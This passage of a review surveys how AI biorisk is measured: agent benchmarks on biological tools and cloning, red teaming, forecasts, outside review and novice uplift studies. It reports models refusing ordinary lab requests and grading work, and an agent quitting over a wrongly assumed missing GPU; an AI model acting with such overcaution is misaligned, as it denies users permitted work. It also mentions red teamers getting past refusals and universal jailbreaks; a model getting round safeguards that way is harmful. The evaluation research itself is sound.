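In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools. EVEscape predicts which mutations help a viral protein escape antibodies, and ESM3 generates new protein sequences. For EVEscape, the researchers removed the results from the published paper and code, then asked the agent to recalculate them and combine some into a single score. An attempt passed only if that score was within 0.01 of the correct value. For ESM3, the agent had to redesign a protein. The researchers checked three things about how the agent operated the tool, such as whether it had used the main functions, and three about the data, such as whether the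 new protein had a suitable length. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task.

Agents that attempted the EVEscape task usually succeeded, and failures often came from a single mistake in otherwise sensible work. Using ESM3, the best closed models could meet all six criteria for green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that biologists use as a marker, but not every time. Grok 4.3 often gave up because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions said it had what it needed and a user could have corrected this mistake in one sentence.

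Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological information the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More information did not reliably help. On an influenza protein, agents did worse as prompts became more detailed, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. The study therefore does not clearly show whether a better-informed user would get more out of an agent.

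On most of the tasks with viral proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused or content filters stopped them, so their results on those tasks reflect safeguards and show very little about ability. The open-weight models seldom refused, and on the fluorescent protein they did about as well as the closed models. But the six criteria were easy enough to meet that they could have missed a real difference in design ability.

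The tasks also left out much of the work. Lee and colleagues had installed the tools in advance, and the ESM3 code included a tutorial on redesigning the same fluorescent protein. They describe the questions with a design goal as measuring "marginal uplift", although the study had no human participants. The study is better read as rule-in evidence for a narrow ability. Current agents can find suitable tools and run at least two of them with little help, so inexperience with such software is a weaker barrier than it used to be.

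### Planning and interpreting ordinary laboratory work

Other agent tests use harmless, everyday biology, which lets evaluators study difficult reasoning with fewer refusals. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling pieces of DNA into a circular molecule that bacteria can copy. In 50 of the 65 tasks, the agent receives a request for a particular DNA molecule and a list of starting materials. It writes a plan as a series of operations, and a simulator carries them out. The plan can use any method, but it passes only if it runs without errors and ends with one product that has exactly the right sequence. In the other 15 tasks, the agent has to work out which molecules an experiment needs.

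At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra did best with 30.6%, and the other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. At the lowest setting, Astra scored 19.4%, so an evaluator who tested it only at that setting would have missed about a third of its measured ability. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 12.3% at the lowest setting to 20.5% at the highest, but each attempt at the planning tasks cost about sixteen times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with more reasoning.

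Astra passed 27% of its individual attempts at the 50 planning tasks, and it solved 36 of them at least once in ten attempts. If it had a 27% chance of passing on every task, it would have solved about 48. Some tasks are therefore fairly easy for Astra, and others are probably too hard for it. Repeated attempts help only a user who can recognise the right plan. Sivakumar and colleagues found that a failed plan typically reads as complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knows what the experiment requires would see the mistake. A novice without a simulator who picks one of Astra's ten plans at random would, on average, have a 27% chance of picking one that passes.

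The agents usually made individual changes to a DNA sequence correctly. In one design task, 38 of 39 submissions contained four correct molecules, but none contained the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation.

Refusals and grading affect the ranking somewhat. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 attempts at the planning tasks, although these were ordinary laboratory requests. Excluding the refusals would raise its pass rate from 15.2% to about 19%, level with Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. Astra judged the written plans in ten of the design tasks, including its own plans. When Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded attempts from six of the systems, its grades matched about 90% of the original outcomes, but it declined to grade 63 of the 450 attempts.

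In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because many benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday results include failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations. Using raw data makes the benchmark more realistic, but the agent still starts with data that somebody else produced, which a novice may never manage to do.

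*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how AI agents choose the next step in research, using 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. It comes from Gamow Labs, a company that produces data on biological experiments, and is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. In each task, the agent sees the records that existed at the time and has to commit to a next step. The agent's score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that it meets, all based on what the laboratory decided.

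Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%, and 182 of the 406 criteria were not met by any agent. The agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something is, but only 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing Astra to evidence it already had. Astra got all five right. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. They may be right, but the hint writers knew the answers, and in one hint they instructed Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something merely correlated with it. An attacker without training would not know to give that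 instruction. Astra also had only one attempt at each task with the hint, and no second attempt without it for comparison.

The 41% score is hard to interpret as an absolute level of skill. Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model could solve trivially, which lowers scores by design. The answer key is also the decision the laboratory actually made, and laboratories sometimes make bad decisions. The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents need such tasks, because it is looking for partners to supply with more of them.

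### Whether a plan works at the bench

None of these tests of ordinary laboratory reasoning checks whether the agent's plan would work with real materials. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator cannot capture every variation in reagents, handling and growth, so a plan that passes might still fail in a laboratory. The simulator could also reject plans that would work. In 246 of Astra's 365 failed planning attempts, the first problem was the design of primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. If the simulator's rules for primers are stricter than real reactions require, some of those plans would have worked.

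Checking an experimental plan properly is difficult even with a laboratory. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because the answer is hard both to find and to verify. Her team had GPT-5 design experiments with a form of green fluorescent protein, which gives a quick and clear signal, and used an automated laboratory system from Ginkgo Bioworks.

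OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports another physical result, in which GPT-5's changes made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This is direct evidence that a model's suggestions can work in a real lab, which no simulator score provides. But the result covers only one protocol, and the efficiency gain does not show what share of a model's plans would succeed.

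A cheaper approach is to use experiments that scientists have already done but not published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of such a test, called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The answers come from real experiments, and the model's training data is unlikely to include them. However, the test covers only prediction, and 21 results are too few to separate two good models. Only laboratory trials with people test whether a person could carry out a correct plan.

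### How to tell whether a biological design works

An AI model for protein design produces a sequence, and researchers want to know whether the resulting molecule works as intended, for example by folding into a stable shape, binding to a target or glowing. Making and testing molecules takes time, so they usually start with a computed score, which is another program's estimate of how good the design is.

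RAND's fluorescent proteins show why such a score is only a proxy. The agents used ESM3 both to generate a sequence and to predict its shape, so an error in the model could affect both steps. Lee and colleagues compared the predicted shape with the original protein's using the template-modelling score, on which 1 means an identical shape. They examined three high-scoring designs closely, and a separate program also predicted shapes similar to the original. The three designs shared only 37% to 55% of their sequence with the original, and only two of the 17 positions that matter for the protein's function were constant across all three. A protein can have the right general shape and still not glow, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that these designs would.

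A good filter can also accept mostly failures if few designs work to begin with. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 designs would work, and that a computed score accepts 90% of the working designs and 5% of the others. It accepts 9 working designs and about 50 that don't work, so a design with a good score has about a 15% chance of working. That is fifteen times better than picking at random, and useful to a researcher who can test 60 candidates. Without laboratory tests, however, researchers don't know how many of the original designs work, so they can't calculate the 15% from the score alone.

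OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports computational and laboratory tests. On most computational tasks, OpenAI's latest general models roughly matched or outperformed specialised biological models, but they were clearly weaker at predicting a complete protein structure. In the laboratory, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and select the candidates, so the laboratory results do not reflect the general model alone.

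The general models generated the designs with only reasoning and ordinary code, which makes the distinction between tests of agents and tests of biological AI models less clear. A test like RAND's can show that an agent struggles to operate ESM3 but fail to detect that the underlying model could design the protein without it.

### When a test creates a hazard

A laboratory can test whether a fluorescent protein works by making it. Using the same method to test whether a model can design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin would require making one. A failed test would be evidence against only that design, while a successful one would create a new hazard that could escape or be stolen, as well as results that an attacker could use.

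Tests on a computer carry a milder version of this risk. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, point out that a test may ask for a task that is also a step in developing a weapon. Building the test can then provide information on how to carry out that step. As a precaution in RAND's study, Lee and colleagues made nothing in a laboratory and withheld the exact prompts, the full list of tools and the influenza sequences that their agents generated. Because these details were withheld, outsiders cannot fully check or repeat the work.

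Lee and colleagues recommend that any future laboratory validation use safe biological proxies. The GPT-6.2 system card, as Turner quotes it, describes a simulated version of this, in which an agent had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. A proxy is informative only if success on it carries over to the dangerous case, which it may not. Green fluorescent protein, for example, is among the most familiar proteins in biology, and ESM3 came with instructions for redesigning it, so a model could do well on it and much worse on something obscure. Confirming that success carries over would require doing the dangerous experiment that the proxy was meant to replace.

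### Deciding which tools and abilities to test

Smith and colleagues recommend that the UK government begin with risk assessments based on scientific literature and discussions with experts. If these assessments identify a risky group of tools but leave it unclear how risky they are, experts could probe those tools directly and then use what they learn to design repeatable tests.

Their main reason is that biological tools vary so much. A test of whether a protein-design tool can produce toxins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes, and each test needs its own specialists. The riskiest tools are also hard to identify in advance. Many academic groups and companies develop leading biological tools, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced language models. The computing power used to train a tool is also a poor guide to its risk. AlphaFold 2, a major advance in predicting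 protein structures, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. The US government's 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, more than thirty times higher.

This is a sensible way to spend limited resources, but in the published literature developers mostly report how well a tool performs on useful tasks, not how easily an outsider could run it. Smith and colleagues listed the skill needed to use biological tools as one of the obstacles to testing them. Once agents can supply some of that skill, attackers can use a tool more easily even though the tool itself hasn't changed. RAND's study showed this effect, which a reading of papers about the tool would have missed.

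According to Lee and colleagues, RAND and the CLTR's Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools identified more than 1,100 tools released worldwide since 2019, and it sets priorities by a tool's maturity, availability and potential for misuse. Lee and colleagues chose EVEscape and ESM3 from the tools it marks for immediate attention. Smith and colleagues recommend a similar order, with a wide survey followed by tests of a few tools. The index ranks tools for attention and does not estimate the probability of an attack. It also leaves out software without AI, which can be just as necessary to a design project.

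In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the capabilities that could do the most harm, meaning those that could help cause a pandemic in people or a comparable epidemic in animals or plants. Harm from agents that do not spread is self-limiting. They also prefer testing for capabilities, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, to testing against a list of known pathogens. Modern biotechnology can move traits between organisms, so a list can miss a new danger and give a false sense of security. They consider only one of their example capabilities of concern to be fully realised and scientifically validated.

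Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their priorities differ from those of traditional biosafety, which focuses more on smaller and more common accidents. They also advise against building evaluations around specific threat scenarios, since nobody can predict exactly how a future attacker would act. This seems to conflict with the NTI working group's view that evaluators can infer little about risk from a test result without a threat model. I think the conflict is smaller than it looks, because evaluators can choose tests based on capabilities rather than scenarios, but still need to consider an actor and a pathway when judging how much a result matters.

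A harder problem is that the capabilities at the top of this list are the most dangerous to validate physically. Pannu and colleagues want the testing done before a model's release, so that developers can still add protections or limit access. For an open-weight biological AI model, only a result obtained before release can change who gets the model, and the developer would usually have to decide from computed scores and harmless proxies.

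## Expert red teaming, forecasts and outside review

A fixed test covers only the problems its designers thought of, so developers also ask specialists to explore a model freely and report anything that worries them. This is called expert red teaming.

### How a red-team exercise works

Most red teamers are virologists, microbiologists, biosecurity specialists or others who would recognise dangerous help. Some teams add people who are good at getting past refusals, or non-experts who ask vaguer questions, as a beginner would. The organisers give them a threat model or a broad goal, and hours or days with the AI model.

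Participants may use the public product, a version that doesn't refuse, or both, depending on whether the organisers want to learn about safeguards, capability, or both.

The experts choose each question based on the last answer. If the model suggests a poor approach, an expert can point out the flaw and see whether the model corrects it. The experts look for correct advice at steps where attackers would usually fail, and for ideas they haven't seen in the literature. Confident mistakes also matter, because they could delay an attacker by months.

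Graders then rate the answers, usually on accuracy, completeness, how hard the same help would be to find elsewhere, and how much it would matter to a particular kind of actor. Ideally, they don't know which system produced each answer. Even so, two virologists can disagree about whether the same answer would save a novice a month or no time.

Anthropic relied heavily on judgments like these to assess whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not, mainly because the model's strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance fell short when people worked with it, which a quiz could hardly have tested. But only three experts gave feedback on the chemical weapons part.

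A small red team can easily miss a dangerous ability. Suppose the ability appears only when someone asks about a particular technique in a particular way, and each expert has a 10% chance of doing so. Three experts working independently would have a 27% chance of finding it, ten would have a 65% chance and thirty a 96% chance. The real chances are probably lower, because people with similar training try similar things. So one well-documented discovery can show that a model has an ability, but a report that experts found nothing means little unless readers know who the experts were and how long they spent.

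A transcript also can't show that anyone could act on the advice. An expert reading it fills in missing details without noticing and skips the bad suggestions, but a beginner can't do either.

Giving people this kind of access is itself risky. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

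### The transcripts of April 2026

In April 2026, the New York Times reported on transcripts in which experts discussed biological threats with AI chatbots. The companies replied that the outputs were public information.

That reply is about the baseline rather than what the models wrote. If a person with a search engine would have found the same material in an afternoon, the chatbot added very little. The transcripts can't settle this because they don't record what similar people managed without AI.

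"Public" can also mean different things. The companies' defence is strong if the whole answer is on one web page, but rather weak if it is spread over twenty papers, some of which contradict each other. The useful part of the chatbot's answer is then the selection, because knowing which published method works is often tacit knowledge.

An easy check would be to give someone who hasn't seen the transcript the same question, a search engine and a time limit. Ackerman and colleagues propose a similar method for selecting prompts for their benchmark. The person shouldn't get the expert's follow-up questions, because searching is much easier when you already know what you're looking for. This check would address the companies' reply, but it wouldn't show whether the person could use the answer.

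Readers also need to know how many exchanges the experts had with the model. Five alarming answers show equally well that a model can produce such answers whether they came from five attempts or 500. But five out of 500 is much weaker evidence that the model would be useful to a novice, who probably couldn't pick out the five good answers as an expert can.

The reply also matters for safeguards. A company that considers some material harmless because it is public has no reason to block it, so its filters may have worked as intended. The disagreement is then about what the filters should block, and a test of how reliably they enforce the company's policy would not resolve it.

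### An earlier dispute about baselines

The argument about public information predates these transcripts. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence on two threat models: a language model helping someone find information and plan an attack, and a biological AI model helping someone design a harmful agent. They found that the threat models were not sound enough and the available tests were not robust enough.

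They found four studies on information and planning. In the earliest, from 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but did not compare the results with what the students could have found online. RAND's 2024 team study, which had an internet-only control group, found no statistically significant uplift, and neither did an OpenAI study of 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or statistical significance.

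Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. I think this conclusion was too strong. They mention the limited samples, and the earlier power calculations show that small studies can easily miss a real effect. They also state that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear in their own table.

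Their other argument, which does not depend on those studies, is that getting information is only an early stage, and an attacker still has to produce a working agent and disperse it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2024 about its o1 models. It reported that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but rated the risk from the o1-preview and o1-mini versions as limited because non-experts would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. The model evaluations supported the statement about experts, but OpenAI assumed, rather than tested, that a lack of laboratory skills would stop non-experts.

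Peppin and colleagues argued that biological AI models still made unexpected errors on basic tasks, that training data was scarce and expensive, and that using the models well took advanced skills. They therefore thought the danger was mostly limited to states and other sophisticated users. They still regarded biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

Later work has met some of their complaints better than others:

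| Complaint in 2024 | Later work |
|---|---|
| Early work lacked a comparison with the internet | Researchers have run many studies with control groups, though accounts of red teaming can still lack one |
| No study connected access to information with later, physical steps | The trial of 153 novices tested laboratory tasks, but no study covers the whole pathway |
| No public experiments on AI directing automated laboratories | OpenAI has had GPT-5 design experiments for one, on harmless proteins |
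| Developers gave too little detail about their methods | A reporting standard now exists, but practice has been uneven |

Benchmarks are easier to describe in detail than red-team results because they usually come with example questions, as Epoch AI noted. The best example of a red-team result may be one the developer has to withhold.

Later results have weakened one of the paper's recommendations. Peppin and colleagues wanted policymakers to concentrate on models built or adapted for biology instead of on all general-purpose models, noting that general models had trouble beating narrow, specialised ones. Since then, OpenAI has reported general models that match specialised ones on most of its computational protein-design tasks, and RAND's agents have operated biological tools with little help. A policy that covered only specialised models would leave out these general models and agents.

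Their call to analyse the whole chain of steps is still valid, but experiments may never fully answer it. Researchers can test parts of the chain with harmless substitutes, but they can't run an attack to see whether it works.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Some researchers ask people to estimate the outcome directly. In a structured forecast, participants give the probability that a precisely worded event will happen by a stated date. In conditional questions, they estimate how that probability would change if something else happened, such as a model reaching a certain score. Their answers show how much a test result would matter to them. Two experts who both call a benchmark result "concerning" may give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

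For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put this baseline risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to about 0.4% if model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also in place.

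An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, or 1.2 percentage points. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum, the increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). The true figure would be higher, because the worst epidemics could kill many times more. A government can compare an estimate like this with the cost of a safeguard, which it can't do with a benchmark score.

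Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but SecureBio's tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so in April 2025. The forecast of a 1.5% risk also depended on other capabilities, so this result alone does not show that the risk is now 1.5%. Experts who are surprised by how early a model passed may also decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. The study was still useful because the experts had said how they would interpret the result before they knew it.

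The estimate with safeguards combines controls on the models with screening by DNA suppliers, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone. It is also the experts' judgment of what would happen if these measures worked, and nobody tested a filter to produce it. For an open-weight model, only the screening could be relied on.

### Forecasts and measurements

A forecast of harm summarizes what people believe. If SecureBio gives the same model the same questions a week later, the score will barely change, but a new panel of experts could give a very different probability. The forecast can also change when the model hasn't, such as when a terrorist group collapses or DNA suppliers tighten their checks. The Forecasting Research Institute's question covered all human-caused epidemics of a certain size, so even a perfect answer would not measure the risk from any one company's model.

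Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for estimates of cause and effect. For example, an expert might think that language models will match top virologists by 2028 only if biotechnology as a whole advances quickly. Her forecast for that future will include dangers from cheaper equipment and better laboratory automation as well as from the models, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could overstate the models' own contribution. To isolate their effect, forecasters would have to imagine everything else staying fixed, which is hard to do consistently.

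It is also hard to check which forecasters were right. A year without a large human-caused epidemic is 98.5% likely if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 99.7% likely if it is 0.3%, so one such year reduces the odds in favour of the higher estimate by only about 1.2%. Halving those odds would take about 57 such years.

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the generalists predicted the results of the laboratory trial of novices more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. That is a reason to include generalists in a panel, but predicting one experiment is much easier than predicting a rare catastrophe.

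### Letting an outsider read the evidence

Forecasters, journalists and most regulators depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers have good reasons to leave out some biological details, but readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient for the developer. In an outside review, the developer shows the evidence to an independent organisation, which publishes its own judgment.

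SecureBio has done this for biology by reviewing Anthropic's unredacted report on chemical and biological risk. One of Anthropic's public risk reports suggests what such a document contains. It treats the production of novel weapons as a separate threat model, for which it separately assesses the models' capabilities, the company's mitigations and the overall risk. It also discusses evidence on "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and how the company deals with them.

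In a published summary, a company might state that experts found a model's advice unreliable. A reviewer with fuller access can read the advice, find out how many experts agreed and check whether the company left out an awkward result. The reviewer can also ask about ordinary details that reports often omit, such as how long the experts worked and which version of the model they used. SecureBio is well placed to ask these questions because it builds biological tests and runs them on unreleased models. For the same reason, it isn't a complete outsider and may be slow to notice weaknesses in methods it uses itself.

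If a company never tested a pathway, an outside reviewer can report the gap but can't fill it without running new tests. A reviewer who relies on the company's files may also be unable to tell whether they are complete.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how useful outside review can be, though that part was not about biology. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR kept that criticism but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence.

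A biology reviewer could agree that a model is unlikely to enable an attack and still find that the company's tests were too weak to show it. That finding would be an important warning about the next model, because the same tests might give a reassuring result for it too. Readers of a summary usually have to accept or reject the company's conclusion and its evidence together.

Whether such reviews happen depends partly on the company. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how reviewers are chosen, when they get access and what their reviews contain. But The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report.

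Anthropic let outside organisations assess a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for some risks, including autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. A second opinion would arguably have helped most there, because the decision depended so much on a few people's impressions. An outside team could have graded the same transcripts without seeing the original grades, and the differences would have shown how much the result depended on the grader.

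## Controlled studies with written and computer tasks

A red-team transcript records what an expert got from a model, but not what the same expert would have managed without it. An uplift study estimates the difference by comparing people who use the model with a control group who don't. The cheapest uplift studies use tasks that people can do at a desk, such as answering questions, writing code or drafting a plan.

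### How the design works

Researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about, often novices, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI. Both get the same task and time limit. Graders mark the work without knowing which group it came from, and the researchers compare the scores.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways the researchers didn't measure. If people chose their own group, those who chose AI might also be better at finding information, and researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or that skill had raised their scores. In blind grading, graders don't know who used AI, so those who expect it to help can't favor its users.

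Benchmarks can't compare people with and without AI because they have no human participants. Red teaming involves people, but Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect. A controlled study also counts every participant, including those who made no progress.

Keeping AI away from the control group has become harder because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers supplied laptops and phones and blocked all known AI tools with firewalls. People in the control group could read online forums but not post on them, and they couldn't use email or messaging apps to ask for help.

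If people in the control group secretly use AI, the study makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 25% with it, and that a fifth of the control group cheats. The control group's success rate rises to 9%. Measured absolute uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and relative uplift falls proportionally more, from fivefold to less than threefold.

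### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams at RAND play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. The plans were about equally viable with and without a chatbot. According to Walsh (2024), RAND recruited 15 groups of three people. Since each group worked on a plan together, the study had about 15 results to compare, not 45, and one unusually good team could shift an average noticeably. Mouton and colleagues wanted future tests to include more models and researchers, and to remove unhelpful sources of variation.

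OpenAI's study of the same year tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students individually. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant. But with 25 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which is large for almost any kind of help.

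The models in the two studies also had different safeguards. RAND's teams used public chatbots and ran into refusals, while OpenAI provided a research version of GPT-4 that refused less, so RAND's result partly reflects the safeguards of the time. Walsh thought both studies should be used to shape future research rather than treated as definitive, which seems right, especially now that the models they tested are so old.

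### A study of novices on eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a much wider range of work. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with AI access could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

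Six of the eight task sets consisted of questions: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, World Class Biology, LAB-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard exam on many subjects) and a molecular biology test. The other two involved longer computer work. One had three coding tasks, such as controlling simulated laboratory equipment, and the other was a multi-part virology design exercise that could take up to 13 hours.

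Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answered the questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Each of them typically did one task, either with AI or without it.

Novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often as those without it, which is a large effect. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The 4.16 seems to describe odds too, because an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%.

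The size of the effect varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Score with internet only | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Virology design exercise | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

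Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. They did slightly worse on the design exercise, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had given both groups the published paper the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to search the literature. If so, AI helps novices elsewhere partly by finding the right source, which fits the earlier point that "public" information can be hard to select. But only about 15 people did the exercise, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

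On one of the coding tasks, neither group scored anything. Such a result can't show whether the model gave no help or gave useful help that was not quite enough to score.

Ten people produced all of the roughly 400 answers on the six question sets. Those answers are enough to show that AI helped those ten, because a jump from 5% to 28% is hard to explain in any other way. They are much less useful for estimating how much AI would help novices in general, because a different ten might include more people who use chatbots well. Participants alternated between working with and without AI, so this part of the study was not randomised in the usual sense, although comparing people with themselves removes the effect of many differences between individuals.

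Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these sets. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can match a specialist with less time on a written question, but not that the novice could do the specialist's job.

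The study also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A language model extracted this figure from participants' notes, and people don't always write down refusals they quickly got around. The same coding found mentions of language model refusals in the notes of 22% of the control group, who had no language models, so its figures on safeguards should be treated with some caution.

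### Why models often did better without the novices

On most of the question sets that allowed the comparison, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models, so many participants would have done better by submitting the model's answers unchanged. The model scored 49.2% in molecular biology, compared with 25.3% for the novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%.

Participants had reasons not to defer to the models. A novice who gets a confident answer can't easily tell whether it is right, and two models may disagree. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. Suppose a model is right half the time and a novice working alone is right 10% of the time. A novice who follows the model on a random half of the questions will get 30% right on average, compared with 50% for following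 it on all of them. Checking helps only if the novice rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring to the models was associated with better scores.

Participants in an uplift study choose the prompts and settings themselves, whereas professionals choose them in a capability evaluation. A small effect in an uplift study may therefore mean that the model has little help to give or that the participants didn't know how to elicit it. Testing the model alone on the same task helps to separate these explanations. Training the participants also helps, and the AI group in the laboratory trial of 153 novices received training in using language models. The result then reflects the combined effect of AI and training, which may be closer to what a determined person would have after some months of practice.

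But the comparison with models alone also makes the models look better than they are, because it gives them problems that someone else has already described well. Researchers know which model is best only after scoring the answers, whereas a participant has to pick one beforehand. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41.3%, almost exactly the average for the models alone.

Only one result clearly suggested that people added something to what the models could do alone, and it is weak evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. There were only 18 questions, and five correct answers would give 27.8%, so the lead amounts to about one question. Some participants had also found questions from the exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

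### Anthropic's trials of plans and protocols

Anthropic runs trials in which people write a plan or a laboratory protocol and graders score it against a list of requirements. These tasks resemble the threat more closely than a set of questions does, because participants have to decide for themselves what to include. The company publishes the results in the system cards that accompany its new models.

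In Anthropic's early trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In March 2025 the company reported that its model had helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail. Two months later, the results for Claude Opus 4 contributed to the company's decision to add protections. The fivefold threshold in the Opus 4 trial may have been impossible to reach.

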